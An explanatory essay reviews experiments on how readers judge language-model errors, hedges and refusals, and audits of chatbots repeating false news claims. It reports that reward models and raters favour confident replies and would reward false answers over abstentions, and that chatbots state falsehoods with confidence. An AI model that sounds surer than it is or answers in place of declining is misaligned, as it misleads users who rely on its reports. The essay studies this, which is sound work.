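Readers are poor at spotting a model's errors from its wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) report experiments with 301 people in the United States. Of these, 122 read ordinary answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. The models' own internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions, so they were a moderately good signal of error, but the answers conveyed hardly any of that information to readers. Longer explanations made people more confident without making them any better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

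Those models are now old, but more recent experiments show how much unnoticed errors can mislead people. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Everyone could decline to answer, and some could consult an AI model. The researchers chose questions that the model nearly always got wrong. In the first experiment, people without the model declined 36% of the questions, and people with access to it declined 6%.

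Three later experiments added financial incentives. Some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. These payments correspond to an error penalty of L = 1. The table shows the share of questions people declined.

| Experiment | No money, without AI | No money, with AI | Money, without AI | Money, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
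| People also rated their confidence | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Reminder of the stakes before every question | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| Same reminder, AI answer shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

In the experiment with confidence ratings and no money, access to the model cut correct answers from 28% to 10% while average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100. Money made people with access consult the model a little less, 4.9 times in six questions instead of 5.4, and raised their correct answers from 10% to 17%. But they still lost about 6 cents per question on average because they answered nearly every question, when declining would have cost them nothing. Like many language models that researchers have tested, they barely adjusted to a stated penalty.

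Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately made the advice bad, so their figures don't show how much harm chatbots do on typical questions. GPT-5.5 and other leading models often answered most of the same film questions correctly. The experiments do show that a fluent answer can remove a person's readiness to say "I don't know", even when the answer is worthless. Marcoccia and colleagues also cite experiments by Shaw and Nave in which people who consulted an erring model became less accurate but more confident, even after errors. This is hard to reconcile with the betting game, unless the difference is whether people could plainly see that the model was wrong.

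People differ in how much they say hallucinations affect their trust. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study, 49% of participants reported that hallucinations had left their trust unchanged, 20% reported a minor drop and 31% a significant loss. Some in the last group hadn't known about hallucinations until the survey showed them one. "Now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure," one of them wrote. Many of those whose trust didn't change may have already expected errors, since only 3% of participants expressed unrestricted trust.

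### A wrong answer or none

People may also notice an error and still prefer it to no answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people in the United States 18 questions on topics such as health, law and finance, with equal numbers of true and deliberately false answers written in advance by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The system refused to answer none, two or four of the questions, depending on the group, with or without a short explanation.

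Participants could partly tell true answers from false ones, rating the true ones 0.8 points more accurate on a five-point scale. But they were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals. The published differences imply average satisfaction of roughly 3.8 for true answers, 3.0 for false ones and 1.4 for refusals. On a scale where a true answer scores 1 and a refusal 0, a false answer scores about two thirds. Training a model on ratings like these would therefore reward it for giving a false answer instead of refusing, whereas binary grading gives an error no more credit than an abstention.

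The refusals didn't significantly lower people's overall ratings of the system, which covered competence, trustworthiness and willingness to use it again, even when it refused 22% of the questions. This is some evidence against Wei Xing's prediction that users would abandon a chatbot that often admitted ignorance, but paid participants in a 17-minute study had no rival chatbot to switch to and no real need for the answers. People with a strong dislike of uncertainty did rate the system that never refused higher, by 0.4 points, and they were worse at telling true answers from false ones.

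Nahar and colleagues also tested whether people trust a model's answers more if it sometimes declines to answer, as advocates of silence hope. Participants rated answers as equally accurate whether or not the system refused other questions. But they had no reason to rate the refusing system's answers higher, because half of the answers were false in every group, so refusals hadn't made the remaining answers more accurate. A fairer test would use a system that refuses mainly when it would have been wrong, and give people time to learn that its remaining answers are better.

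The preference for an answer matters because developers use human judgments in training. Typically, raters compare two replies to the same request, and developers train a second program, called a reward model, to predict the raters' choices. They then train the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that raters in such comparisons tended to mark down texts that expressed uncertainty. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found a similar bias in reward models, which systematically favoured replies to which the researchers had attached high confidence scores.

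These findings support the earlier suggestion that raters' preferences, and not only binary grading, make finished models sound so sure. Both studies are from 2024, and companies may have changed their instructions to raters since then. However, *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) cites an experiment by Xu and colleagues in which moderately uncertain wording led to higher trust, satisfaction and performance than very hesitant or very confident wording.

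### What a hedge changes

In the most detailed experiment on hedges, *I'm Not Sure, But...*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. One group had only the internet. The other three also saw replies from an AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight questions. The first of these three groups saw no hedges. For the second, half of the replies began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for the third, half began with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The researchers placed the hedges at random, on both right and wrong replies.

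| | No hedges | Impersonal hedges | First-person hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 80.9% | 77.6% | 74.8% | 58.4% |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 67.9% | 72.8% | 74.2% |
| Belief that the AI is trustworthy (1–5) | 3.90 | 4.00 | 3.86 | – |
| Wish to use the AI (1–5) | 3.25 | 3.36 | 2.91 | – |

First-person hedges raised accuracy by nearly nine percentage points. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system, without changing how trustworthy they thought it was. A company that chose between versions only by customers' willingness to use them would have dropped the one that helped customers most.

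Even with first-person hedges, people did no better than the group without the AI. The hedges also seem to have helped largely by making people more careful with every reply, including those without a hedge. Within the first-person group, accuracy was almost the same on hedged replies (75.7%) as on unhedged ones (73.6%). When the AI was wrong and didn't hedge, they were right 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw a hedge.

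Wariness is useful when half the replies are wrong, but it can do harm when most are right. In the first-person group, a hedge on a wrong reply raised people's accuracy by 8.4 points and a hedge on a right reply lowered it by 3.0, so random hedging helps only if the AI is right less than about 74% of the time. The limit is about 57% for the impersonal wording, which lowered accuracy more when the reply was right. These are rough estimates from an exploratory analysis, but they show why hedging every reply suits an unreliable system better than a reliable one. For hedging to help people who use a reliable system, the hedges have to fall mostly on its errors.

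Steyvers and colleagues gave people explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", then analysed only the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal probability. In those cases, people's estimates of the model's accuracy became better calibrated, and they distinguished right answers from wrong ones better. But people also gave their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, and those answers were no more accurate.

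The likely reason is that they had no better way to answer. Most knew little about the subjects, and across the multiple-choice experiments they went along with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, let people follow links and search the web. Reported internet searches rose from 23% to 34% when a reply included a first-person hedge. Knowing that an answer is doubtful improves a decision only when the reader can check it, find another answer or leave the matter open.

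### Chatbots that stopped refusing news questions

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, asked ten leading chatbots about false claims then circulating in the news. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of prompts that got no response fell from 31% to zero, while the share of replies that repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35%.

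The third possible outcome, a reply that debunks the claim, also became more common, though the other two changes alone make guessing look harmful. The table adds two monthly audits, NewsGuard (2025) for June and NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). The debunking figures for both Augusts are calculated from the other two columns.

| | Repeated the false claim | No response | Debunked the claim |
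|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

Over the year, debunkings rose by 14 percentage points and repeated falsehoods by 17. If each debunking earned one point and each falsehood lost one, the chatbots' score would have slipped from 33 to 30. With three points lost per falsehood, it would have dropped from −3 to −40. NewsGuard's verdict also depends on its scoring rule. Its monthly audits count both non-responses and false claims as failures, so failures fell from 49% to 35%. Yet NewsGuard's *One-Year AI Audit Progress Report Finds that AI Models Spread Falsehoods* (2025) reported that the average fail rate had doubled, which is true only of the rate of false claims.

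The audits can't isolate the effect of guessing. The chatbots gained web search during the same year, and NewsGuard blames unreliable websites, some of them part of Russian disinformation networks. A chatbot that repeats a planted story has found a bad source, which is a different failure from making up an answer. The false claims tested also changed from month to month, and between June and July 2025 non-responses and falsehoods both fell. In August 2025, when all the chatbots answered every prompt, Claude repeated 10% of the false claims and Inflection's Pi 57%, according to AdNews' *AI false information rate nearly doubles* (2025). These figures are rough, since each chatbot got only about 30 prompts, but a gap that wide must come from something other than the willingness to answer.

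In a much larger study, BBC/EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries checked how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. The assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, and 45% of the replies to the main set of questions had at least one significant problem. The most common problem was sourcing (31%), followed by accuracy (20%). Several assistants still named Francis as pope after his death and the election of Leo XIV. The broadcasters treat the low refusal rate as part of a wider problem of over-confidence.

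An earlier BBC study found a refusal rate of 3%, but the BBC's own results from the two rounds offer a better comparison. Between those rounds, refusals fell from 13 to one, and the share of replies with significant problems fell from 51% to 37%. Gemini accounted for 12 of the 13 earlier refusals. In the later round it refused nothing, and its rate of significant accuracy problems fell from 46% to 25%. Answering more questions therefore coincided with fewer errors, the opposite of NewsGuard's finding. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of guessing any better than NewsGuard's, because in the later round the BBC tested newer models and mostly different versions of the products, and asked some different questions. Measuring that effect would require giving the same model the same questions and search tool, and changing only its instructions about when to decline.

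Neither study measured what readers believed or did afterwards. A separate BBC survey, which the broadcasters cite, found that just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, completely trust AI to produce accurate summaries. The survey also suggests that news sources would lose some trust over errors they didn't make, since 42% of adults said they would trust the original source less if an AI summary of it contained errors.

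A single survey can't show whether trust is rising or falling. Use has grown, and Nahar and colleagues cite an estimate that language models reached 53% of the population within three years. That growth shows that known errors haven't driven people away, but not that people trust what they read. They may use chatbots mainly for tasks where errors matter little, or check the answers that matter. But some people don't check even when a great deal is at stake, as happened with the lawyers who filed invented citations.

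### When a hedge helps

Together, these experiments suggest that a hedge helps when it is specifically worded, rare enough to stand out, and about a particular claim that the reader can check. The evidence for each condition is uneven.

The case for specific wording is fairly good. *Relying on the Unreliable* measured how often people would rely on an answer, rather than look it up, depending on the phrase that opened it.

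| Opening phrase | Share who would rely on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The percentages suggest only about 25 judgments per phrase, so small differences mean little. But the gap between "not sure" and "fairly sure" is large. If a model says "I'm not sure" about everything from a wild guess to an answer with an 80% chance of being right, most people will discard the good answers with the bad. Phrases in the middle of the range are more useful, provided the model uses each one only for a particular level of confidence, as faithful uncertainty requires.

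Evidence on how the frequency of hedges affects trust is more indirect. When Kim and colleagues added hedges to half of the replies, people became less willing to use the system, which one participant called "very non-committal". Nahar and colleagues ran the closest test of frequency, but on refusals rather than hedges. When the system refused two of 18 questions, a short explanation raised satisfaction with a refusal from 1.2 to 1.9. When it refused four, the explanation raised satisfaction only from 1.2 to 1.4, which was not statistically significant. If hedges work the same way, readers will accept an occasional hedge that comes with a reason but lose patience with frequent ones. If half of a model's answers are doubtful, it can't hedge rarely without leaving some of them unmarked, so declining more of the questions is the better remedy.

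Attaching a hedge to one claim, as in the earlier example of the bridge's opening date, should help because the reader then knows what to check. None of the experiments above compared such a hedge with a general warning, so this condition rests mostly on reasoning. If a model flagged single words, readers might take the unmarked words as confirmed. Flagging a whole claim, such as a date, a dose or a citation, is probably more useful because a reader can look it up.
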